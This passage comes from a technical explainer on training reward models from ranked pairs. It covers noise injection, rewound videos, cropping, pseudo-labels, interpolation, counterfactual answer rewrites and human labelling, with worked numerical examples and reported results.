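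On HalfCheetah, D-REX scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. The cloned policy scored −116, worse than the demonstration it copied, but its noisy versions were still useful for ranking. On Hopper, D-REX averaged 2,072 with a standard deviation of 1,574, above the best demonstration's 1,168 but below GAIL's 2,700.

Atari games tend to last longer when the player does well, so a reward model might learn only that staying alive is good. As a control, Brown and colleagues trained a second agent on a constant reward of 1 per step.

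| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of the seven games, but in three of those six the constant reward did too. Q*bert shows the largest gain but is the weakest evidence, because the D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing because D-REX beat the best demonstration in both, while the constant reward failed because a player can prolong an episode indefinitely by doing nothing. In Pong, the D-REX agent did worse than both the constant reward and the average demonstration, which scored 3.7.

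The Atari rankings also contain some human knowledge about the games. Without noise, the cloned policies often got stuck, for example by never releasing a new ball in Breakout, so the lowest noise level was 2 percent. Brown and colleagues also added four clips in which the player does nothing and ranked them below everything else. Without these clips, some agents stayed on the start screen and collected a small reward for every step.

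### Whether the amount of noise matters

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that this discards how much noise was added. Trajectories at noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 percent produce the same labels as trajectories at 0, 50 and 100 percent, although those at 0 and 1 percent are almost equally good. The Bradley-Terry loss makes this worse. It sets no limit on the gap in predicted reward when the less noisy trajectory is always ranked higher, and training pushes the rewards at 0 and 1 percent apart as hard as those of any other pair.

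Their method, SSRR, replaces the ranking with a target value. It first trains a policy and a rough reward function by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy trajectories with the rough reward, and fits a curve to the scores:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Here η is the noise level, and c, k, x₀ and y₀ are parameters to fit. A second reward function then learns to give each trajectory a total reward equal to the curve's value at its noise level, and the final policy trains on this second function. With c = −2, k = 5, x₀ = 0 and y₀ = 2, for example, the targets are 1 without noise, 0.98 at 1 percent, 0.15 at 50 percent and 0.01 at 100 percent. The two sets of trajectories that D-REX cannot tell apart now get different targets.

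Chen, Paleja and Gombolay report an R-squared of 0.996 for the sigmoid fit, against 0.812 for D-REX. (A later study cites the same two numbers as correlations between the learned and the true reward.) The policies they trained on the new rewards also outperformed D-REX's on three simulated robots. However, they chose among their reward functions by correlation with the true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

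That later study, *Aux-AIRL* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021), tested which parts of SSRR produce the gain by keeping the pipeline and changing only the curve. One test fitted each type of curve to the rough reward, and another, on HalfCheetah alone, used parameters picked by hand. The table gives the average true return of three runs, with the standard error in brackets. The demonstrations scored 1,130 on Hopper and 1,085 on HalfCheetah.

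| Curve | Hopper, fitted | HalfCheetah, fitted | HalfCheetah, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,917 (102) | 1,149 (945) | 3,376 (638) |
| Linear | 2,447 (199) | 821 (209) | 4,947 (515) |
| Quadratic | 1,630 (340) | 775 (419) | 2,521 (798) |
| Exponential | 2,529 (315) | 476 (881) | 2,046 (1,229) |

The sigmoid was not the best curve on Hopper, and the hand-picked curves did better than the fitted ones on HalfCheetah. Cui and colleagues call the fitted curves comparable on both robots. That is generous for HalfCheetah, where only the sigmoid's average is above that of the demonstrations, but the errors are too large to rank the four curves.

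When Cui and colleagues removed the curve and trained the second reward function to match the rough reward, no run beat the demonstrations on either robot. They conclude that SSRR and D-REX work because both force the reward to fall as noise rises, and that the exact shape of the decline matters little. They then added the constraint that reward falls with noise to AIRL as an extra loss, which raised the return from 1,873 to 2,192 on HalfCheetah and from 1,189 to 1,454 on Hopper. They describe the work as preliminary, and both tasks reward running faster, which is an easy goal to extrapolate.

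Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, cite this finding but still try to use the size of the difference. They assume that the gap in return between two trajectories is proportional to the distance between the policies that produced them. Besides the usual ranking, their reward model learns similar internal representations for trajectories from similar policies. They report a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward and a 95 percent improvement in performance on HalfCheetah. Their reward model also takes whole stretches of a trajectory as input instead of single steps, so this gain cannot be credited to the distances alone. On the evidence so far, it is essential to rank the pair in the right direction, and information about the size of the difference may improve the results.

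### Altering the video instead of the robot's actions

Injecting noise is easy in a simulator, but a real robot that moves at random can break things, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. For real robots, it is easier to alter an existing recording.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes successful behaviour look worse by playing part of a video backwards. Its reward model predicts progress from an instruction and the frames so far. For frame t of a successful video with T frames, the target is t/T. Suppose a 100-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup. A program cuts it at frame 60, just after the grasp, and appends frames 59 down to 40, so the robot appears to grasp the cup and then drop it. The target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40, whereas the original video has a target of 0.80 after the same number of frames. Training uses these targets directly,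 without a pairwise loss, but they imply a ranking of the original above the altered copy.

ReWiND also pairs videos with the wrong instruction and labels their progress as zero. A video of a robot opening a drawer is a success for "open the drawer" and a failure for "pick up the cup", so the same video can be the better or the worse one in a comparison.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model on 17 simulated tasks that were not in its training data. For each task, they collected failures, near-successes and successes from a policy at different stages of training, then compared the reward model's ranking of the three groups with the correct one. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. A version trained without rewinding scored 0.56, and the best competing reward model scored 0.47. Training on rewound successes therefore helped the model judge genuine failures,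 since the test videos showed a policy's real attempts.

They then used the reward to train policies. On eight new simulated tasks, the success rate (averaged over the middle half of the results) was 79 percent, about twice that of the best alternative. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12 to 68 percent, while the best alternative from the simulations went from 8 to 10 percent. In these runs, a person also signalled each success, which added a bonus to the policy's reward. In simulation, policies trained on the bonus alone had success rates that stayed near zero.

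*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses two similar alterations. It clips successful videos before the task is finished, which turns them into partial successes, and it replaces the instruction with one that the video does not satisfy. Clipping a video this way lowers its label, whereas cropping both clips in a pair leaves the label unchanged. *DenseReward* (2026) adds failures from a simulator, where nobody has to clean up after a failure such as a dropped cup.

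These edits to recordings can only reuse footage of a success, so a rewound, clipped or mislabelled video of a robot pouring nuts onto a plate never shows nuts spilled on the table.

### The case for real failures

In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that this limit is serious and that robotics researchers should collect and publish real failures. Most public robot datasets contain almost only successes because they were built for imitation and their makers filtered out failures. According to the paper, reward models trained on these datasets learn signs of progress that correlate with success and give high scores to behaviour that people would reject.

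To test this, Tian and colleagues took videos from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies on tasks of their own choice and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They compared three reward models with the evaluators' rankings:

- ReWiND, which they trained on Open-X, a large collection of successful robot demonstrations, with artificial failures made from the successes.
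- GVL, which asks a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to reason about the frames and score them without any further training.
- Dopamine, a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically constructed labels of task progress.

The models ordered 72–77 percent of pairs the way the evaluators did for picking and placing objects, where guessing would give 50 percent. Agreement dropped to the low-to-mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to 52–62 percent for using tools.

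Two videos illustrate the errors. In one, a robot lifts a lid with two hands and puts it on the table, but knocks the bowl on the way, which the instruction had forbidden. All three models gave this video high rewards. In the other, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land outside the plate. GVL and ReWiND kept raising the reward as the nuts spilled.

The second experiment added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where a failure is easy to see, but not on tool use. Accuracy on the hardest tasks rose, by about 10 percent, only when the prompt also included a reward for each moment of the failed attempt. To get these rewards without hand annotation, Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times, kept a set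 of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the losing attempt's scores as the example.

The paper answers four objections:

- Vision-language models have already seen accidents and failures on the web. Tian and colleagues reply that such footage rarely shows robots and carries no human judgement about which behaviour deserves a penalty.
- The models may lack the necessary senses, such as touch and force. But the human evaluators could recognise the failures without them.
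- Measuring a reward model's uncertainty might be cheaper than collecting failures. With only successes in the data, however, it is very hard to estimate how often the model will approve a failure.
- Formal rules could replace learned rewards. Tian and colleagues accept this in part and expect the two to complement each other, since rules have been difficult to scale to open-ended settings.

They also see a use for artificial failures. They call for better simulators and for video models that can generate failures, as well as the release of failure data, more evaluation on physical robots and better benchmarks. They prefer a cycle in which failures from deployed robots improve the simulator, which then produces more varied failures.

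The best defence of artificial failures comes from ReWiND's own results. Rewinding raised the rank correlation from 0.56 to 0.82 and helped a real robot learn five tasks, all without recorded failures. ReWiND also reports that the reward model needs a few successful demonstrations from the place where the robot will work. Without them, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18, a larger drop than leaving out rewinding caused. Tian and colleagues trained their version on Open-X, so some of its errors on RoboArena may be due to missing local demonstrations rather than artificial failures.

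Their experiments also don't compare real and artificial failures directly. Of the three models, only ReWiND was trained on artificial failures, but all three got worse on harder tasks. The gains from real failures came from prompting GVL with examples from the same tasks as the test, and nobody retrained a reward model on real failures. A fair test would train the same model twice, once on artificial failures and once on real ones, and compare the results on new tasks.

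The claim is most convincing for failures of execution. Rewinding can imitate a dropped cup, and a swapped instruction can imitate picking up the wrong object. Neither can imitate a robot that completes the task but damages something on the way, which was the kind of failure the models failed to detect.

### Ranking a stronger language model above a weaker one

Bad text is much easier to produce than bad robot behaviour. One can put the same question to a smaller and a larger model and rank the smaller model's answer lower. Or one model can answer twice, once with a prompt that asks for care and accuracy and once with a prompt that asks for a careless reply. The size of the model or the wording of the prompt then determines the ranking, as the noise level does in D-REX.

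As with noise, the assumption holds on average but fails for many pairs. Suppose the stronger model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and the weaker one 50 percent, and that their errors are independent. Only the stronger model is right on 40 percent of the questions, and only the weaker one on 10 percent, so when exactly one answer is correct, one label in five is wrong. On the other half of the questions, both are right or both are wrong, and the label mostly reflects differences in style. In practice, both models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so fewer labels are wrong but more pairs differ only in style.

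*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that such pairs can be useful even if neither answer is good. After training on pairs that ranked a 3-billion-parameter model's answers above those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an 8-billion-parameter language model matched Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3 is an open model with the same starting point, but its training data relied on much stronger models such as GPT-4o. Plain fine-tuning on weak answers, by contrast, can make a model worse. The paper proposes that the model learns from the difference in quality within a pair, which would also explain why D-REX could start from a clone that was worse than its demonstration.

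This result concerns the language model trained directly on the pairs. It does not show that a reward model fitted to the same pairs would score a good answer from a third model highly, since that model's style might resemble the weaker model's.

### When the reward model learns the mark of the alteration

Every method of making behaviour worse leaves traces in the lower-ranked behaviour. If these traces are easier to detect than the failure itself, the reward model can predict the labels correctly from the traces alone. The table lists likely traces and the errors a reward model would make if it had learned to rely on them.

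| Alteration | Mark on the losing side | Failure that would score too high | Good behaviour that would score too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Jerky movement | An arm that glides smoothly past the handle | Quick corrections during a difficult grasp |
| Rewinding | Reversed motion | Nuts that spill while the pouring continues | Backing away to get a better grip |
| Clipping | A short video | A full-length attempt that fails at the end | A fast success |
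| Swapped instruction | Objects that don't match the words | The right object, handled roughly | The right task in unusual words |
| Weaker language model | Its typical style or length | A fluent wrong answer | A correct answer in plain words |

Suppose the door robot's reward is a times how far the door opens plus b times how smoothly the arm moves. In a typical noise pair, the original might be ahead by 1 on opening and by 2 on smoothness, so the reward agrees with the label whenever a + 2b is positive. A reward with a = 0 and b = 1 meets this condition but ignores the door, and more pairs of the same kind would not rule it out.

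Suppose the data also includes one pair in which a jerky arm opens the door and a smooth arm misses the handle. The jerky arm ranks higher. It is ahead by 1 on opening and behind by 2 on smoothness, so a − 2b must also be positive. Together, the two conditions require a to be more than twice the size of b, whether b is positive or negative, which rules out a reward for smoothness alone. One real failure can therefore rule out a reward that fits thousands of altered copies, provided that the failure lacks the jerkiness that the alteration adds.

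Experiments have shown errors of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found that when their reward model is given the position of every frame in a video, it can predict progress by counting frames. This raised the correlation between its scores and progress in successful videos of new tasks from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the correlation for ranking failures against successes from 0.82 to 0.71. They therefore mark the position of only the first frame. The D-REX agents that waited on the start screen also fit this pattern. Brown and colleagues attribute the waiting to a small positive reward for staying alive, but an agent that does nothing also avoids the random movements found in the lower-ranked clips.

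A learned reward can correlate highly with the true reward and still produce a poor policy. In one of Cui and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, the correlation was 0.97 on the trajectories they checked, but the policy trained on the learned reward scored −699. In another run with the same type of curve, a learned reward with a slightly lower correlation produced a policy that scored 2,419. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour earns the most learned reward, and that behaviour may not resemble any of the noisy trajectories.

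The mark an alteration leaves is less of a problem if it also appears in the better clip. Both clips in a pair can have the same length, and adding a little noise to the better clip makes jerkiness a less reliable clue. Ranking a complete video of a fast success above a longer failed attempt stops the reward model from relying on length. Mixing several alterations also helps, because jerky movement or reversed motion then identifies only some of the altered clips.

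## Multiplying pairs by cropping, interpolation and pseudo-labels

A damaged copy of a behaviour ranks below the original, but smaller alterations, such as cropping, can leave the ranking of a pair unchanged. A program can apply these to both behaviours in a labelled pair and keep the label, so one judgement on two clips of a robot opening a door yields hundreds of training pairs. Interpolation and pseudo-labelling also multiply a small set of labels. Interpolation blends the two behaviours in a pair into new ones of intermediate rank. Pseudo-labelling uses the reward model's own predictions as labels for pairs that nobody has ranked.

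### Cropping both clips

SURF, the method by Park and colleagues for learning from few labels, starts from two labelled segments of 60 steps each and crops them in three moves:

1. Draw a length between 45 and 55 steps.
2. Draw a starting point in each segment separately, anywhere that leaves room for the crop.
3. Cut both segments to that length and attach the original label.

A 45-step crop has 16 possible starting points in each segment, which makes 256 pairs. Across all eleven crop lengths, one label covers 1,441 different pairs. SURF draws new crops at every training step, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same pair twice.

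The justification for cropping is that a person who prefers one clip would probably still prefer it if both clips started or ended a moment earlier. This is plausible for walking, where every second looks much like the next, but less so when the reward comes in a short burst.

Cropping can make a correct label wrong. Suppose two segments each last 50 steps. In A, the arm reaches for the handle and earns nothing for 45 steps, then pulls the door open and earns 4 in each of the last 5 steps, for a total of 20. In B, the arm nudges the door the whole time and earns 0.2 per step, for a total of 10. The label correctly ranks A first, and the crops keep that label. Any 45-step crop of B earns 9, while a 45-step crop of A earns 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20, depending on how much of the ending it includes. Three of these six totals are below 9, so half of the new labels are wrong.

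Longer crops are less likely to be mislabelled. At 46 steps, two of the five starting points in A give a wrong label, and at 47 steps one of four does. From 48 steps on, every label is right. More generally, if the reward per step lies between 0 and r, cutting c steps can lower the better clip's total by at most c × r, so the label stays correct whenever the gap between the two totals before cropping is larger than that.

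The wrong labels in this example are also systematic, since each ranks reaching for the handle above nudging the door. A reward model trained on them would learn to reward reaching. That might help at first, because the arm has to reach the handle before it can open the door, but the arm might also learn to hover at the handle.

Park and colleagues varied the spread of crop lengths on Walker-walk, in which a simulated two-legged body has to walk. Spreads of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps on either side of the middle length all gave better results than training without crops, though 20 did slightly worse than 10. Walking earns reward at nearly every step, so this is an easy test for cropping. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) took 20 crops from every labelled pair, which improved performance on most tasks but not all.

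Other small alterations are riskier than cropping. With 100 labels on Walker-walk, multiplying the recorded states by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping did, and adding Gaussian noise to the states made the agent worse than no alteration. Park and colleagues suggest that the noisy inputs may be the cause. A crop contains only states that the robot visited, whereas noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every coordinate can turn a walking posture into one that the body cannot take. D-REX avoids this problem by adding noise to the robot's actions, so the robot really performs the behaviour that is recorded.

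### Labels from the reward model itself

A robot in training records far more behaviour than anyone has time to label. SURF draws pairs of segments from these recordings and computes the Bradley-Terry probability for each pair with the current reward model. It takes the likelier winner as the label, but uses the pair only if the probability is above a threshold. Park and colleagues set the threshold at 0.999 for three tasks and 0.99 for the others. SURF then crops the two segments and adds them to the loss:

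loss = average over labelled pairs + λ × average over unlabelled pairs

Pairs below the threshold count as zero in the second average. The weight λ is 1. Each batch contains four times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones, because many of the unlabelled pairs fall below the threshold.

A threshold of 0.99 is less strict than it looks, because it corresponds to a gap of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 between the total rewards of two clips. SURF's reward model outputs values between −1 and 1 per step, so over 60 steps an average difference of 0.08 per step is enough. A threshold of 0.999 requires a gap of 6.9, or an average difference of 0.12. A small difference that persists through the clip therefore passes the filter, even if it is unrelated to the task.

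Suppose that in the first labelled clips the arm always moves fast when it turns the handle, and that the reward model gives a fast arm 0.1 more per step than a slow one. SURF then draws an unlabelled pair in which a fast arm misses the handle and a slow arm turns it. If the reward model has learned nothing about the handle, the fast clip's total reward is 6 higher, so its predicted probability of being preferred is 0.998. This passes the 0.99 threshold, so SURF ranks the successful clip lower and trains on that label. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training raises the reward for speed. Once the extra reward for speed reaches 0.12 per step, the gap is 7.2 and the pair would pass the stricter threshold too. Pairs with smaller differences in speed also start to pass, with the same error in their labels.

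The threshold removes pairs on which the reward model is unsure, where its errors are most likely to be random. It keeps any systematic errors that the model makes with high confidence.

A single pseudo-label has little effect on the reward model, because the slope of the loss −ln p with respect to the reward gap is −(1 − p), which is only −0.01 at p = 0.99. A real label that contradicts the prediction has a slope 99 times as steep, so the mistake can grow only where no such label arrives. SURF trains three reward models and requests labels for the pairs on which their predictions differ most, but an error shared by all three causes no disagreement and so doesn't prompt a request for labels.

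On Walker-walk, thresholds from 0.97 to 0.999 worked about equally well, and 0.95 did worse. Performance also dropped slightly with seven unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, which Park and colleagues attributed to overfitting to the unlabelled data. Tuning λ made more difference than tuning either of these settings, though they kept it at 1 in the main experiments.

### What SURF gained, and with what kind of labels

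Park and colleagues added cropping and pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. This earlier method lets the robot explore before it has any reward, and recomputes the reward of stored experience whenever the reward model changes. All labels came from a scripted labeller, a program that ranks segments by the true reward.

On Window Open, in which a simulated arm has to open a window, SURF with 400 labels matched an agent trained directly on the true reward. PEBBLE was far behind with the same number of labels, and needs 2,500 to reach that level, according to the paper that introduced it. SURF matched the true reward on four of the six arm tasks, but some tasks had much larger label budgets, such as 10,000 for one with a hammer.

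On Walker-walk with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE when used alone, and the combination did best. The advantage was largest with 50 or 100 labels and smaller with 200 or 400, as one would expect of methods that get more training data from existing labels.

Because the scripted labeller never makes a mistake, these results do not show what happens when SURF crops pairs with wrong labels. If one original label in ten is wrong, about one crop in ten also has the wrong label, and a single wrong label can appear in up to 1,441 different pairs. Copies of one error cannot cancel out the way errors in independent labels tend to, so a thousand crops of one pair are much less useful than a thousand independent labels.

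Hu and colleagues also question how much the pseudo-labels matter. Their method, QPA, beat SURF on all six locomotion tasks with the same number of labels and no pseudo-labels. It requests labels only for the robot's most recent trajectories, on the grounds that labels on behaviour the policy has abandoned do little to improve it. Half the data for each policy update also comes from those recent trajectories. The comparison suggests that choosing better pairs to label can help more than pseudo-labelling the rest, but it does not show that pseudo-labels are useless, because QPA differs from SURF in several ways.

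### Blending a worse and a better trajectory

Interpolation creates behaviours that nobody performed. In the ranking game, Sikchi and colleagues take one trajectory from the learner and one from the expert, both of the same length, and average them step by step. Let w be the weight on the better trajectory:

mixture(w) = (1 − w) × worse + w × better

Its target in the ranking game's loss, which otherwise pulls the learner's states towards 0 and the expert's towards k, is w × k. With k = 10 and three mixtures, the targets are evenly graded:

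| w | Behaviour | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The learner's trajectory | 0 |
| 0.25 | Mostly the learner's | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Halfway | 5 |
| 0.75 | Mostly the expert's | 7.5 |
| 1 | The expert's trajectory | 10 |

The five behaviours form ten ranked pairs where there was one. (The paper's formula puts its weight λ on the worse trajectory, but its list of rankings has the mixtures improving as λ rises. The two run in opposite directions, so a reader who implements the method should define the weight explicitly, as above.)

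The rankings are true if the true reward is linear in the observations, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the recorded numbers plus a constant. The reward of an average of two states is then the average of their rewards. Adding up over all steps gives

total(w) = (1 − w) × total(worse) + w × total(better)

which rises steadily with w as long as the better trajectory really is better. If the learner's total is 20 and the expert's is 60, the three mixtures earn 30, 40 and 50. This holds even when a mixture is physically impossible. Two runners half a stride apart average out to a body whose legs hardly move, but if the reward is forward speed, the mixture still has a recorded speed between theirs.

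The rankings can be wrong when the reward is not linear. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, and knocking over the vase loses it 10. The learner passes a metre to the left of the vase and earns 4, while the expert passes a metre to the right and earns 8. At w = 0.25 and w = 0.75, the mixture passes half a metre from the vase and earns 5 and 7 respectively. At w = 0.5, it hits the vase and earns 6 − 10 = −4. Two of the ten rankings are therefore wrong, because they place the mixture at w = 0.5 above the learner's route and above the mixture at w = 0.25.

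The error affects the learned reward. Only the halfway mixture visits the spot where the vase stands, so the best-fitting reward there is 5, while the learner's route scores 0. The policy can then earn more by moving towards the vase. If the robot runs into the vase and breaks it, the next round adds the learner's own visits to that spot with a target of 0, which lowers the reward there too late to prevent the damage.

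The vase example also shows why interpolation is useful. Without mixtures of the two routes, the loss does not constrain the learned reward on the floor between them, so the reward there could be flat or jagged. Adding mixtures makes the reward rise from the learner's route to the expert's, so the learner gets more reward for every small step in the right direction.

That smoothness also makes the reward distinguish less sharply between the expert's states and the learner's. Suppose the expert makes 30 percent of its visits to one state and 10 percent to another, and the learner does the reverse. The best scores for the two states are 7.5 and 2.5. Adding a halfway mixture, with a target of 5 and 20 percent of its visits to each state, changes them to 6.7 and 3.3. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that extra rankings can loosen their performance bound in this way. They expect the easier search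 for a good policy to compensate, and final performance did not suffer in their experiments.

The main experiments used five mixtures and targets that rise faster near the learner. For the three mixtures above, these curved targets would be about 3.5, 6.2 and 8.3 instead of the even 2.5, 5 and 7.5. If the true reward is linear, the curved targets preserve the order of the mixtures but not their real spacing, which the even targets match. The robots still learned faster with the curved targets, probably because these targets reward a poor learner more for its first improvements.

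### How much interpolation contributed on the walking robots

When Sikchi and colleagues tested the ranking game with a single expert trajectory, they used tasks that mostly reward forward speed, which suits interpolation. The table gives the average score of five runs after 2 million steps, on the same scale as before, from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (the expert). PAL refits the reward to the current learner, while RAL keeps the learner's whole history. Among the six methods compared with the ranking game, f-IRL scored best on every robot except Ant, where OPOLO did. Both methods learn from an expert's states without its actions.

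| Robot | PAL with mixtures | RAL with mixtures | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 87 | 99 | 97 |
| HalfCheetah | 94 | 101 | 96 |
| Walker | 94 | 93 | 101 |
| Ant | 99 | 93 | 93 |
| Humanoid | 97 | 94 | 78 |

The clearest gain over earlier methods is on Humanoid. On Walker, both variants fall short of f-IRL.

Interpolation accounts for little of this. Sikchi and colleagues trained PAL with and without mixtures, keeping every other setting the same. The mixtures made learning steadier and reduced the practice the robots needed, but the researchers describe the improvement as relatively small. They credit most of the gain to the ranking loss, the range of the reward and the schedule of updates. Blending whole trajectories worked better than blending randomly chosen states, and better than weight decay and spectral normalisation, two standard ways of keeping a network smooth.

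Even with interpolation, the ranking game failed on two harder tasks, opening a door with a gripper and turning a pen in a robotic hand. It succeeded when Sikchi and colleagues added ten other trajectories ranked by true reward.

### Why the extra pairs carry no new judgement

As with noise injection, many extra pairs can impose the same condition on the reward. Suppose the door robot's reward is a × opening + b × speed. If the preferred behaviour in the one labelled pair is ahead by 1 on opening and by 2 on speed, then a + 2b must be positive.

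Two mixtures of these trajectories with weights 0.75 and 0.25 differ by 0.5 on opening and 1 on speed. Ranking the first above the second requires 0.5a + b to be positive, which is the same condition. Every other pair of mixtures gives this condition too. Crops that remove a tenth of each clip differ by roughly 0.9 and 1.8, which gives nearly the same condition. Where a crop differs more, its label depends on the assumption that cropping preserved the ranking. A pseudo-label is computed from the current values of a and b, so it always agrees with them.

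A reward for speed alone passes all of these tests, just as a reward for smoothness alone fitted the noise pairs. To rule it out, we need a pair in which the faster arm does worse, labelled by something other than the reward model. Cropping, interpolation and pseudo-labels add examples and make the reward smoother, which can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but they add no judgement about what the task is. Sikchi and colleagues expect their own mixtures only to make the reward easier to optimise.

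### Rewritten answers for language reward models

For text, counterfactual augmentation can construct the missing pair. A language model rewrites an answer to be longer or more technical while keeping the content roughly the same, so the feature varies largely independently of quality. Unlike cropping, this adds a judgement, because somebody has to decide which features should not affect the ranking.

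Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested it on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They first exaggerated one feature at a time in existing answers and asked three people to compare each exaggerated version with a plain one. The preferences of four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

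The training data was part of the cause. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5 percent of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. The reward models greatly amplified these modest tendencies. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, for example by padding the answer with jargon, and kept the chosen answer as the preferred one. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs together with ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers.

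Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average. The difference between how often reward models and people preferred the exaggerated answer halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the average hides large differences between the features:

| Feature | Change in conflict with people (percentage points) |
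|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

With 100 test pairs per feature, the three smaller changes amount to a few pairs each and may be noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The original reward models preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. The new pairs may all have had correct labels, since the rejected answer was already the worse one. But the added feature appeared only in rejected answers, so it identified which answer had been altered, as jerky movement does in noise-injected clips. Comparing reward models' preferences with people's before adding such pairs would show which features need correcting.

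Labelling a pair as a tie avoids putting a stylistic feature, such as bullet points, on the losing side. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as equal. Neither answer is now relevant, so a reward model that scores the one with bullet points higher is wrong. The tie trains the model to reward bullet points only when the content fits the question. The method also rewrites answers to change their real quality and ranks them accordingly. The ties are partly a safeguard for these rewrites, which can change style as well as quality.

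A rewritten answer can also be used to weight an existing pair instead of forming a new one. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removes surface features such as formatting and wordiness from the chosen answer and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. The pair's training weight is 1 minus the average change, with an extra deduction if the lead reverses and a minimum of 0.1. If removing the formatting cuts the lead from 1.5 to 1.1, the pair's weight is 0.6. If the lead falls to −0.2, the weight is 0.1. Labels don't depend on the rewrite, so a bad rewrite can't create a false ranking, though it can give a good pair too little weight.

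The weights have to be updated as the reward model changes. On the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, where presentation is a poor guide to quality, a 4-billion-parameter reward model scored 41.3 percent with ordinary training, 38.5 percent with weights computed once before training, and 50.0 percent when Liu and colleagues updated the weights throughout. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent on these pairs, so the method mostly stopped the models from preferring the wrong answer and did little to help them recognise the right one.

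## Collecting rankings from people

Cropping, blending and rewriting all create more labels from existing ones. Those existing labels often come from people, who watch two clips or read two answers and pick one. People can apply standards that nobody has managed to write down, but they are slow and inconsistent, and sometimes most of them make the same mistake.

Christiano and colleagues established the practice of collecting rankings from people in deep reinforcement learning. Their contractors spent between half an hour and five hours on each experiment, at three to five seconds per comparison, which works out to between 360 and 6,000 comparisons. With so few labels, the choice of pairs and how the question is asked matter a good deal.

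### The procedure

1. Choose the pairs, either at random or by a rule that looks for informative ones.
2. Write the instruction. It should describe success at the task and say what to ignore.
3. Show the two clips side by side, cut to the same length, with left and right assigned at random.
4. Offer four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or "cannot tell".
5. Gather votes from several people on each pair, or at least on a sample of the pairs.
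6. Combine the votes into one label.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, used this format with a large crowd. They described successful completion of the task to participants and told them to consider only the behaviour visible in the videos. For walking, they reused the wording of Christiano and colleagues. They took the majority answer as the label and discarded any pair for which that answer was "cannot tell".

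"Equally good" and "cannot tell" need separate buttons because they have different effects on training. Training on a tie moves the two clips' total rewards closer together. "Cannot tell" might only mean that the camera angle hides the door handle, which is no evidence that the totals are equal. If neither answer is available, people have to pick a clip, and their choices may depend on something irrelevant, such as which clip was on the left.

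A majority vote also discards the strength of the preference. If 35 of 50 people prefer clip A, the majority label is 1, the same as if all 50 had preferred it. Using the vote share of 0.7 as the label preserves that strength and keeps the fitted reward gap moderate.

Including a few pairs with a known answer helps to screen out careless annotators. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people videos of a simulated self-driving car and mixed in two such checks, one where a car crashed into a guardrail and one where a car ran a red light. Only 146 of 259 participants passed. Passing required them to prefer the good driving strongly and report extreme confidence, so the filter probably also removed some attentive people who gave more moderate answers.

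### Choosing pairs by disagreement

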